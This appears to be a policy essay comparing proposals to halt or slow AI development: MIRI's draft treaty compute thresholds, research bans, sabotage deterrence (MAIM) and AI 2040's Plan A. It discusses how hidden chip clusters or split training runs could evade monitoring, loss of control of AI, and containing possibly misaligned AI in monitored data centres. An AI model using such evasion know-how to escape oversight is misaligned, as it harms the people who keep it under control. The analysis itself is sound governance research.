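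Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size costs around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. It uses about a quarter of the compute behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and a fifth of that behind OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. The draft counts operations in the format the developer used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever total is higher, so switching to a smaller number format doesn't lower the count.

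Unlike Miotti's treaty, the draft regulates only new training. People could keep using older models, including those above the limit. Companies have released the parameters of many such models, and Scher and colleagues think it infeasible to stop people using them, but they think governments can prevent large modifications. The draft therefore classes any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, and bans it above 10^23 FLOP.

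Articles II and IV leave open whether several training runs on the same model count together. If runs count separately, a developer could improve an old model through a series of runs that each stay just below 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors could refuse these runs, because every run above 10^22 FLOP needs their approval. They could not refuse a long series of runs below 10^22 FLOP, so a real treaty would have to specify whether runs are added together.

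For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the compute in advance. An American and a Chinese inspector must be present at the site, and either can withhold approval. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. An international technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also exempt fields such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even from the ban at 10^24 FLOP.

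Scher and colleagues would let anyone train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. They chose this level because hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and because models trained with so little compute have so far appeared harmless. They add that such models could become harmful if research continues despite the agreement.

### Sixteen chips for two years

Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Article V gives governments 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared and monitored facilities. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, more than almost any individual would spend. Smaller clusters may stay where they are, on the assumption that they are too slow to reach the ban level in a practical amount of time.

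MIRI puts that time at 730 days. The calculation assumes that the chips work in an 8-bit format, in which an H100 performs about 1.98 x 10^15 operations per second, and that they reach 50 per cent of that speed:

16 x 1.98 x 10^15 x 0.5 = 1.584 x 10^16 FLOP per second

10^24 / (1.584 x 10^16) = 6.31 x 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days

The same chips would take 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic", meaning that most groups would be slower. The larger run would take two and a half years if the chips ran at 40 per cent of full speed, and four years if they ran at 50 per cent in a 16-bit format.

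MIRI notes that a two-year training run would be unprecedented and that someone might detect it, but concedes that inspectors probably can't monitor clusters of this size reliably. A hidden cluster of 100 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 117 days. Article V requires all clusters to be registered within 120 days, but the timetable in the draft's appendix has authorities registering clusters of 100 chips by about day 100 and clusters of 16 only in the second year. A group that hid slightly more than 16 chips and started at once could be at least halfway to the banned level before inspectors found it.

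The 730 days is also the time needed to perform a fixed number of operations, not to reach a fixed capability. If methods improve threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 1.1 x 10^23 in two years, which 16 H100s could perform in 81 days. To keep the same protection, the technical body would have to lower the permitted cluster size along with the training thresholds.

### Why the limits start so low

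MIRI does not think today's leading models are dangerous in the relevant sense, but its ban would cover training runs far smaller than theirs. This is mainly because nobody knows how much compute it would take to build a superintelligence. Scaling laws cannot predict the amount, since they assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and both are changing. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

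A limit on training is no longer enough once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run. Governments would then have to monitor what people do with finished models, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive and perhaps impossible. This may happen fairly soon. AI companies have said that they cannot rule out that their models give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI has announced plans for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A widely available model that could do AI research would also make a research ban much harder to verify.

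The low starting cap also has to allow for efficiency gains during the one to two years that MIRI estimated would pass before the agreement takes effect. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP could by then match a run that used 3 x 10^24 to 9 x 10^24 FLOP when the draft came out, which is roughly DeepSeek-R1's level or somewhat above it. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it could match a run of 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and most of the intended margin would be gone before the treaty began.

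MIRI admits it is betting that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement starts. It is also betting that illegal research afterwards will not make superintelligence possible with 10^22 FLOP, the most that anyone may use without inspection. Large secret clusters would be a further danger whether or not these bets succeed.

A rough calculation indicates how slow illegal research would have to be for fixed thresholds to work. If a superintelligence needs slightly more than 10^24 FLOP at the start, illegal research must improve efficiency less than a hundredfold while the agreement lasts. Over 30 years, that allows gains of at most about 17 per cent a year (100^(1/30) ≈ 1.17). If the initial requirement is 10^27 FLOP, the limit rises to about 47 per cent a year, which is still below Gundlach's 60 per cent, the lowest of the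 measured rates. Over such a long halt, the research ban would have to suppress most progress, or the technical body would have to keep lowering the thresholds.

### The objection that the limits are too strict

The largest known training runs in late 2025 used about 5 x 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the proposed ban level, and caused no catastrophe. On MIRI's assumptions, 16 H100s would need about 1,000 years for a run of that size, and they might not have enough memory to do it at all. If governments would be satisfied with a small cluster taking 50 years to match those models, and allowed for methods ten times as efficient, they could permit 32 chips instead of 16, or 64 if developers worked in a 16-bit format.

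The reply is that the cluster limit follows from the ban level. Anyone who thinks danger might begin a little above 10^24 FLOP has to keep unmonitored clusters from reaching that level, which 16 chips can already do in two years. The underlying disagreement is therefore about whether the ban should start at 10^24 FLOP.

The safety record of existing models is much stronger evidence about what models trained with 5 x 10^26 FLOP could do using the methods of 2025 than using those of 2030. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a tenfold allowance for better methods lasts about two years.

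The objection becomes stronger if the research ban works. Methods would then stay close to those of 2025, and a limit of 5 x 10^26 would permit models much like the ones people already use, so the stricter limit would mostly prevent useful models. MIRI accepts that a limit set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table", and hopes that the dangerous level is above today's best models. It prefers the lower limit because nobody knows how far above them that level is, and because negotiators can change the limit. The procedure for changing it therefore matters for raising the limit as well as lowering it.

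### Who may change the numbers

Article III gives the Coalition Technical Body, acting through its Director-General, the power to propose new numbers. An Executive Council oversees this body. The council's first members are the United States and China, and it may later admit others. It acts only by consensus, and each member can veto any decision of the technical body.

If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can act alone and immediately change the training thresholds, the 16-chip limit or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

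This procedure suits sudden discoveries better than gradual progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one such discovery, the Transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at the usual rate of threefold a year. Gradual progress at that rate makes a threshold only about 9 per cent too high after 30 days, so in most months there is no obvious emergency, and a single government can block a correction.

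Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. But the rule makes it just as hard to tighten them, and a fixed threshold becomes laxer every year. Vetoing a reduction has much the same effect as voting for a relaxation. Either country might veto one if it believed that it had better secret methods than its rival and would benefit from a higher limit. The draft has no schedule of automatic reductions, which would reverse the default by lowering the threshold unless both governments agreed to stop it.

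The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, one of the precedents cited for a numerical cap, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Kilotons measure the power of the explosion itself, so research does not make a 150-kiloton explosion more powerful, but it does let developers train a more capable model each year with the same 10^24 FLOP.

To correct for this, the technical body needs to know how quickly methods are improving. Article XIII lets it test models that developers train within the limits, including those in the monitored band between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If models of the same size keep getting better, the thresholds are too high. The tests can also detect new prompting methods that improve an old model's performance. However, developers in the monitored band are allowed to use only approved techniques, so testing their models would reveal little about what illegal researchers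 had discovered. The body would depend on whistleblowers and member states' intelligence services for that information.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but a different voting rule. Its council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the parties elect. If the council has not reached consensus on a change after 24 hours, it decides by a majority of the members present, so six votes are enough when only the minimum of ten members attend. The Director-General again has emergency powers for 30 days.

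A majority could therefore lower the threshold over the objection of any single government, including the United States or China. Both countries might refuse to join on those terms, or leave after losing a vote. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement is viable without both of them, and that fewer decision-makers can respond faster. Their rule makes it easier to get the two countries to sign, but the threshold would then be harder to lower.

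| Proposal | Training ban above | Lower tier begins at | Who can change the numbers | Rate of reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No number | None | Not specified | None |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | 10^24 | No number | The consortium | None |
| Miotti | 10^24 | 10^21 | Yearly conference, later an agency | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | Technical body, with a US and a Chinese veto | None |
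| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 10^24 | 10^22 | Technical secretariat, with majority approval from 15 states | None |

### The case for banning research

Scher and colleagues rely more on slowing algorithmic progress than on repeatedly lowering the threshold. Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts methods for training across scattered computers, which could escape monitoring, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A division of the technical body would decide which work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

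Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because a limit on compute alone leaves developers free to improve their methods. If those methods become three times as efficient each year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks to a third of its size each year. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

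Steady progress would give some warning, so the authors worry more about a sudden advance like the Transformer, which could make the thresholds obsolete before the council met. They also worry that approaches other than today's neural networks might need far less compute from the start. They point out that people learn from much less data than current models do, which means far more efficient methods must be possible.

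A cap might even encourage research that makes it less effective, because a developer who is not allowed to use more compute has a stronger reason to find ways to train with less. The developer also has a stronger reason to split a large run into smaller ones that each stay below the limit.

Enforcement would begin with the few people with the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Article IX also draws on the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which found peaceful work for Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not sell their expertise elsewhere.

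### The case against banning research

The strongest reason for doubt is that small research projects are hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to notice a project with many researchers and chips, but acknowledge that a few people with ordinary hardware could develop a new approach to AI. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. By Barnett's count, about half of past innovations could have come from projects too small for the draft's inspectors to detect. A ban on publishing and funding research would still slow the spread of new methods between developers, even if it could not stop people from discovering them.

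The ban might also be less necessary than it seems, because a cap on training runs would probably slow algorithmic progress by itself. If progress under a cap fell to Gundlach's 60 per cent a year, the unmonitored cluster would take about six years to shrink from 16 chips to one, instead of two and a half. Regular reductions in the threshold might then be enough for a pause of a few years, but not for a halt of several decades, because even at the slower rate the threshold would have to fall to the level of consumer hardware long before the end.

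Restricting research could do great harm to science. The boundary between general and specific research is unclear, because a better way to train a medical model may work just as well for a general one. Researchers would need rulings from an international office on what they may study, teach or publish. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, might need some of the restricted experiments, although the halt is meant to give that research time.

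Scher and colleagues cite two American legal precedents as evidence that governments can restrict research, but both are also less reassuring than they appear. American law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a publication that planned to reveal how the hydrogen bomb works. The United States also used arms-export rules to hold back private work on cryptography, but only until 1996.

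On balance, whether a treaty needs a research ban depends mostly on how long the treaty has to work. A short pause could rely on a threshold that falls quickly, but the longer halt MIRI has in mind could not, unless algorithmic progress is far slower than anyone has measured. If some research continues despite the ban, as seems likely, the technical body would still have to lower the thresholds, and either of two governments could block it from doing so.

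### Official positions in late 2026

If states adopt its draft, MIRI expects them to do so in stages. In the sequence it sketches, the United States and China first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then share information about their most powerful systems and notify each other of major training runs, and only after that negotiate limits on training.

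Britain's plans resemble the early steps. It intends to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). States could agree on all four aims without choosing a compute threshold.

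In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It has not become law. The bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). A ban based on what a system can do does not weaken when training becomes more efficient, so that part of the bill would not need a compute limit that falls over time. But regulators would have to judge a system's abilities before its training was finished, which nobody can yet do reliably.

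## Deterrence by threat of sabotage: a red line without an agreed number

A government that cannot get its rivals to sign a treaty can still threaten to disable their AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers will do this by default, because none would let a rival gain the military dominance that superintelligence might bring. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A state that expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance should not find the attempt worthwhile.

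The sabotage might start with covert interference in a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. This escalation ladder gives the rival several chances to back down. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explains that nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state acts before anyone has attacked it. The state therefore has to judge from outside when a rival's project is becoming dangerous, which makes its choice of deterrence trigger important.

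### What would set off an attack

Hendrycks and colleagues would have states act against a rival's bid for "strategic monopoly", with each state deciding for itself whether it faces one. They don't tie this trigger to an amount of training compute. Their clearest example of such a bid is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors by carrying out AI research without human help. Hendrycks has described thousands of AI systems doing this research. He expects that the recursion would take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it.

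MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and three of them concern the red line. The rival must be unable to do what the deterring state wants to prevent without crossing the line, the deterring state must be able to monitor it, and both must understand where it is. Recursion meets all three conditions poorly as a red line. AI systems take over research gradually, so a rival can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. A model built to write software will probably also be good at AI research, whatever its developer intended. And fully automated research comes so late that other states may have almost no time to respond.

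Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They add that if this proves too optimistic, states could adopt earlier red lines once they have inspections or other ways to verify what a rival is doing. But MIRI had already pointed out that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know whether a rival has crossed the line, yet is supposed to obtain them by threatening to act if the rival does.

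Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that compute is an unreliable trigger for sabotage, even though large data centres are visible. If American analysts saw China stockpiling advanced chips, they might infer a race to superintelligence when the chips were for a national cloud service. They could also miss a new model design that needed few chips. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 partly because better algorithms had reduced the infrastructure it needed.

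Other critics think no good trigger exists. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), writing for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and misreads what it sees. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives the lack of a clear red line as one reason China might never attack an American project. He still estimates a roughly 25 per cent chance that MAIM will delay AI development by at least six months.

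### Whether the trigger has to fall

Suppose a state does choose a compute trigger. Whether it has to lower the trigger over time depends on what it is afraid of.

If the danger is a fixed capability, such as expert help with mass-casualty weapons, the trigger has to fall by the efficiency factor g each year, just like a treaty threshold. If the danger is a rival's lead, the calculation is different. Let F(t) be the compute of the state's own largest training run and R the largest advantage in compute it will tolerate. When both sides have equally good methods, the trigger is

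L(t) = R x F(t)

A trigger set relative to a state's own training compute needs no adjustment for algorithmic efficiency, because better algorithms help both sides equally. A state that has trained with 10^26 FLOP and tolerates a tenfold advantage would set its trigger at 10^27. If its own runs grow fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for frontier language models, the trigger rises to 2.5 x 10^28 after two years. Over the same period, a trigger that starts at 10^26 and is tied to a fixed capability would fall to 1.1 x 10^25 if algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3).

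With a rising trigger, the state no longer has to estimate how fast algorithms improve in general, but it does have to know how much better its rival's methods are than its own. If the rival has secret methods that are five times as efficient, the trigger should be a fifth as high. The trigger also rises only if the state's own runs grow. If a shortage of chips held those runs at 10^26 FLOP while the runs of a rival that started level grew fivefold a year, the rival would cross the line in about 17 months without doing anything unusual.

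Delaney treats the danger as relative. In his view, no particular level of AI would suddenly let the United States dominate China, and China would probably be safe as long as its own systems stayed nearly as good. But Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that a state will lose control of its AI, which would threaten its rivals even if their own systems were nearly as good. An appendix to their paper lists expert-level virology, highly sophisticated cyberattack and fully autonomous AI research as critical capabilities, and these are also fixed levels rather than leads over a rival. They deal with terrorism mainly through nonproliferation, by keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and threatening small actors with sabotage raises separate problems.

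A state that fears both dangers should act at whichever line is lower. Suppose that loss of control becomes possible at 10^28 FLOP, and that the state will not tolerate a rival's run above 10^27 because of the lead it would bring. The line based on the lead is lower at first, but it rises fivefold a year while the loss-of-control line falls threefold. They cross after about ten months, and from then on the falling line is the lower one. The state could then avoid lowering its trigger only if it stopped worrying about loss of control, for instance because researchers had solved the problem.

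### Two private estimates of the same line

A treaty body can publish one value of g for everyone, but under deterrence each government makes its own estimate. Even careful estimates can differ a lot. Suppose two rivals agree that 10^26 FLOP is the danger level today, but one believes that g is 3 and the other believes that it is 20. Both values are within the published range.

| Years from now | Line if g = 3 | Line if g = 20 | Ratio |
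|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 x 10^25 | 5 x 10^24 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 1.1 x 10^25 | 2.5 x 10^23 | 44 |
| 3 | 3.7 x 10^24 | 1.3 x 10^22 | 296 |

After t years, the ratio between the two states' red lines is (20/3)^t. If the first state trains a model with 10^24 FLOP in the second year, it will think the run is below the line by a factor of 11, while the other state will think it is four times over. Although both accepted the same limit, this could end in sabotage without either state lying or being careless.

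Intelligence services would struggle to enforce either line. At full speed, 1,100 H100s would reach the higher line in 117 days, and 25 would reach the lower one in the same time. Both clusters are far smaller than the 10,000 chips below which Koopmanschap and Barten think detection gets much harder. A large data centre is easy to find, but the largest in Epoch AI's data could in principle reach the higher line in about two hours and the lower one in under three minutes. A foreign observer could hardly tell such short runs apart from the data centre's ordinary work.

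Secret algorithms make the disagreement worse. A state that discovers a much better training method has reason to lower the line it applies to its rival, because the rival may find the method too. To justify the change, it would have to reveal that the method exists. If it keeps quiet, the lower line may look like a pretext. Each government also wants others to think its methods are inefficient, so that they tolerate larger runs from it. Arnold expects states to spread false information to understate their progress. Governments would therefore have little reason to trust each other's public statements about g.

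Karl Mueller of RAND argues in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, even if those beliefs are wrong. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps places the main danger in the period before advanced AI arrives, when states know least about each other's abilities. She thinks a faster and more open race could shorten this period. But faster progress would also widen the range of plausible values of g, unless the openness extended to training methods.

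### Why a moving number makes a weak threat

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) examined how enemies who can barely communicate still settle on limits in war. Each side has to guess where the other expects it to stop, so limits tend to form at places both sides notice, such as a river or a border. A complete ban on a weapon works the same way. Both sides can understand "no gas" without discussion, whereas "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances.

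Several such limits held in the Korean War. The United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb across the Yalu River into China, and its enemies did not attack American bases in Japan, as Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* recounts. Both sides observed these limits without a treaty, even though the fighting within them was ferocious.

A limit of 10^26 FLOP is a round number, but nothing in the world changes when a training run passes it. Without agreed counting rules, two governments could also disagree about whether a run had passed it. After a year at g = 3, the limit would be 3.3 x 10^25, which is no longer round. A state could keep the numbers round by dividing the limit by ten every two years (a g of about 3.2) or every year (a g of 10), but just before each cut the limit would be up to ten times too high.

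Conspicuous limits also grow stronger the longer states observe them. In *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, his 2005 Nobel lecture, Schelling credited much of the non-use of nuclear weapons to a taboo that American officials had already noticed in 1953, and he thought the weapons were unique largely because people perceived them as unique. Each further year without nuclear war strengthened the taboo. A compute limit that changes every year has no such history, and each change reminds states that it can be changed again. The timetable for changing it might become a custom if states followed it for long enough, but the limit would lack that support in its early years.

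MIRI would prefer red lines at an earlier stage, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A ban on making advanced chips is nearly as clear a line as Schelling's "no gas", and chip factories are hard to hide. The ban would still become less effective as algorithms improved.

Lowering a compute trigger also makes the threat harder to believe, because it adds targets. Only a few companies can train at the frontier, but dozens of models are already above 10^24 FLOP. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A threat to start a war over an ordinary company's 10^24 FLOP run is much less plausible than a threat to start one over the world's largest project. Even against a single project, sabotage may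 not achieve much. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, covert attacks slowed both countries' projects but never stopped them, though the sample was small.

### Ways to set the trigger

A published schedule would do most to solve the problem of private estimates. Both governments would know next year's number even if they disagreed about g, and developers could plan around it. But the schedule only works if the more worried state accepts it. A government that privately believes g is 20 will see a schedule based on 3 as permission for dangerous projects, and may attack projects that are below the published line. A rival would also know exactly how much compute it could use without crossing that line.

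Periodic review limits how far the estimates can drift apart. If the two rivals in the table agreed on a new number every year, their red lines would never differ by more than a factor of 6.7, and if they did so every six months, the maximum would be 2.6. But agreeing each time is roughly what a treaty requires. If one state announces a lower number on its own, the other will probably treat it as a new demand.

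Hendrycks and Khoja defend some deliberate ambiguity about what would trigger sabotage. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where that line is. Laws also constrain people with vague words such as "reasonable". Delaney adds that Russian aircraft are deterred from flying further into NATO airspace even though Russia doesn't know exactly when NATO would shoot. If the trigger is ambiguous, states don't need a schedule for lowering it, and a rival can't plan to stay just below it.

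In these examples, a government knows when its power grid has failed or a foreign jet has crossed its border, so the only uncertainty is how it will respond. With a training run, it may not know that anything has happened. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, lists the clear red line of a nuclear attack among the reasons nuclear deterrence works. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state could use mild sabotage to signal to a rival that it has gone too far. The rival would have to recognise the sabotage and guess the reason for it, but a covert attack on a training run might look like a technical fault.

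A trigger based on evidence of capability avoids the question of g. A state would act on signs that a rival's AI was running its research or could disable a nuclear arsenal, however much compute the training had used. This is closest to what Hendrycks and colleagues propose, and it tracks the danger more directly than a count of operations does. But the state can get this evidence only once the model exists, and only from spies or from tests that the rival permits. Those tests can miss dangerous abilities.

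The most workable arrangement is probably for a state to demand an explanation or inspection when a rival crosses a compute line, and to resort to sabotage only if it has evidence of a dangerous capability. An error in g would then usually cause a diplomatic dispute rather than an act of sabotage. This would not solve the circularity that MIRI describes, since the rival could refuse the inspection, but the state would at least see the refusal and could respond to it.

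Some analysts favor strategies that need no trigger. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, and proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects while making their own societies and infrastructure more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND suggest a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and do not try to restrict the pace of AI development. These strategies make sense if the main danger is that fear of a rival's lead will start a war. They offer less protection against loss of control, because resilience can reduce the damage but every state would remain free to take the risk.

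### Projects that were permitted when they began

A falling red line eventually rules out projects that were acceptable when they started. If the line starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls steadily at g = 3, a run of 5 x 10^25 FLOP that takes eight months would begin at half the line and finish slightly above it. A state can deal with this by applying the line in force on the day a run starts, provided its rival declares the start date and doesn't extend the run later.

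Models trained before the line is lowered are less of a problem than they seem. A model trained today with 9 x 10^25 FLOP would in two years be at about eight times the line. But it would have been trained with today's methods, so if the schedule is correct, it would be no more capable than a new model trained then with 10^25 FLOP, which the line would permit. There would be no reason to attack its owner unless the owner kept improving it. An exemption for old models would therefore need to limit further training, as MIRI's draft treaty does.

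Data centres are harder to exempt because they can run new methods as soon as someone invents them. With the same hardware, a site that needs 117 days to reach the original line could reach the lowered one in 13 days after two years, and in less than 12 hours after five. A rival would then have far less time to notice a forbidden run.

Lowering the line below the level of an existing project also turns deterrence into what Schelling called compellence, which means making a rival stop or dismantle a project rather than keeping it from starting one. A deterrent threat can remain in place indefinitely without anyone having to act. Compellence usually takes a deadline, and the rival has to give way in public after spending billions of dollars. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state loses about as much by halting a programme as by having it sabotaged. A government facing that choice might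 as well carry on and hope that the attack fails or never comes. If it expects the line to fall, it also has a reason to start its largest runs early and to protect its data centres before they become targets.

Promises tend to work better than threats for this purpose. A state could give several years' notice of each reduction, or let its rival keep using an affected site to run existing models under inspection. It would also have to hold its own projects to the lower line. Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI development while racing ahead with its own. But Delaney also expects that a China worried enough to attack would be willing to slow down in exchange for American restraint.

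## AI 2040's Plan A: a ceiling that rises while algorithmic progress is slowed

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends an agreement between the United States and China that would let AI become more capable at a pace the two governments set together. The group, which earlier wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, presents this recommendation, Plan A, as a year-by-year story. In the story, the two governments reach a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

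The deal starts with AI chips, as Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the few factories that make the chips, trace those already sold, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other side's inspectors can enter. Monitoring equipment, which would take a year or two to develop, lets each government see what the other's chips are doing. Either government could also destroy the other's data centres, but it would lose its own as a result.

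Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba keep training and selling models at these sites, up to a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. The governments stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is at about the level of the best human experts. Because the plan does not assume that these systems share human goals, it relies on guarded data centres and constant monitoring to contain them while they work on alignment. AI 2040 does not expect the same methods to contain a superintelligence.

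This ceiling limits what a system can do, so it doesn't weaken when training becomes more efficient. Deadlock is also less dangerous than under MIRI's draft treaty. If the two governments can't agree to raise the ceiling, it stays where it is, whereas the treaty's fixed threshold becomes laxer while governments disagree about lowering it. But the ceiling only works in the inspected data centres. Nobody measures what models can do elsewhere, so only a lack of compute keeps a secret project below the ceiling.

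### Why the growth should come from compute

Forethought reports that the plan would let training runs grow from about 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035. That averages about 4.6-fold a year over nine years, close to the fivefold annual growth Epoch AI has measured since 2020. Plan A therefore barely slows the growth of training runs overall, so most of the delay has to come from slower algorithmic progress, including progress that AI systems would otherwise make by doing the research themselves.

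The reason for this choice is that a secret project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. One of the authors makes the point in the discussion below the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a list of open questions that followed a day after the scenario. Let F be the compute of the largest legal training run, X the compute of the largest run a hidden project can manage, and A the efficiency of the methods everyone knows. The effective size of each run is then

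legal = F x A

hidden = X x A

Suppose the two governments want legal models to improve as much as they would from a hundredfold increase in compute. If they do this by raising F, the hidden project gains nothing and falls a hundred times further behind. If the improvement comes from A instead, the hidden project improves by the same factor, which brings it closer to a dangerous capability without increasing the legal models' lead.

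### How the plan would slow algorithms

The main measure for slowing algorithmic progress is mandatory publication. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, companies would have to publish the architectures, training methods and alignment techniques used in frontier training, while the data centres that serve customers would stay private. A company that has to share its discoveries with competitors has less reason to invest in making them, and the AI Futures Project regards this fall in investment as a benefit. It accepts that some algorithmic progress will continue, partly because alignment research probably can't succeed without it.

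MIRI's draft would instead restrict publication. Critics of Plan A argue similarly in the discussion of the scenario that nobody can withdraw a much more efficient method once it is public, and that people might use it to improve older models whose parameters are already available. One reply is that secrecy wouldn't help much if American and Chinese officials were present in each other's laboratories, because both governments would learn the method and each could then run it in secret.

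Publication may also fail to remove the incentive to develop new methods. The first company to use a method still gains some advantage, and many researchers want to publish, so a rule requiring it could attract talent. A podcast host reports in the same discussion that Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, found this argument compelling and agreed that the slowdown would have to come mostly from regulation.

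In the scenario's example of such regulation, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model pick up new abilities after its release. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, but American regulators want it banned because their safety checks depend on testing a model before people use it. The two presidents argue, threaten each other and finally agree to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that this is bargaining by force, and that an international agreement is supposed to provide procedures for settling such disputes. It doubts that either country would expose its data centres to destruction without those procedures. One of the scenario's authors replies that the group debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and considers even loose bargaining an improvement on the present.

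The missing procedure matters more for research than for the ceiling, because a new method is already public and other laboratories are copying it while leaders argue. Deadlock over research therefore favours the side that wants faster progress. Another participant in the discussion imagines an understaffed American regulator facing a series of small improvements, none alarming enough to justify a diplomatic fight, and doubts that this kind of regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two.

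### The plan's deadline

The authors want the deal to achieve its purpose within a decade or two, partly because agreements between rivals tend to decay. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and Alexander notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

Hidden chips are another reason. The group estimates that the two governments could locate about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A supplement on covert projects estimates that China could secretly divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) if it began a year before the deal. The group calculates that a project with the missing chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors.

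The "more than a decade" figure depends heavily on how much research slows when compute is scarce. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that an intelligence explosion takes six times as long with a tenth of the compute, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio holds for each further tenfold reduction, a project with 1.5 per cent of the compute would take about 26 times as long. An explosion that would take six months with all the compute would then take about 13 years, with a range of about 5 to 22 years across the interval. This calculation is much cruder than the group's own model, but it shows that the figure could be much lower.

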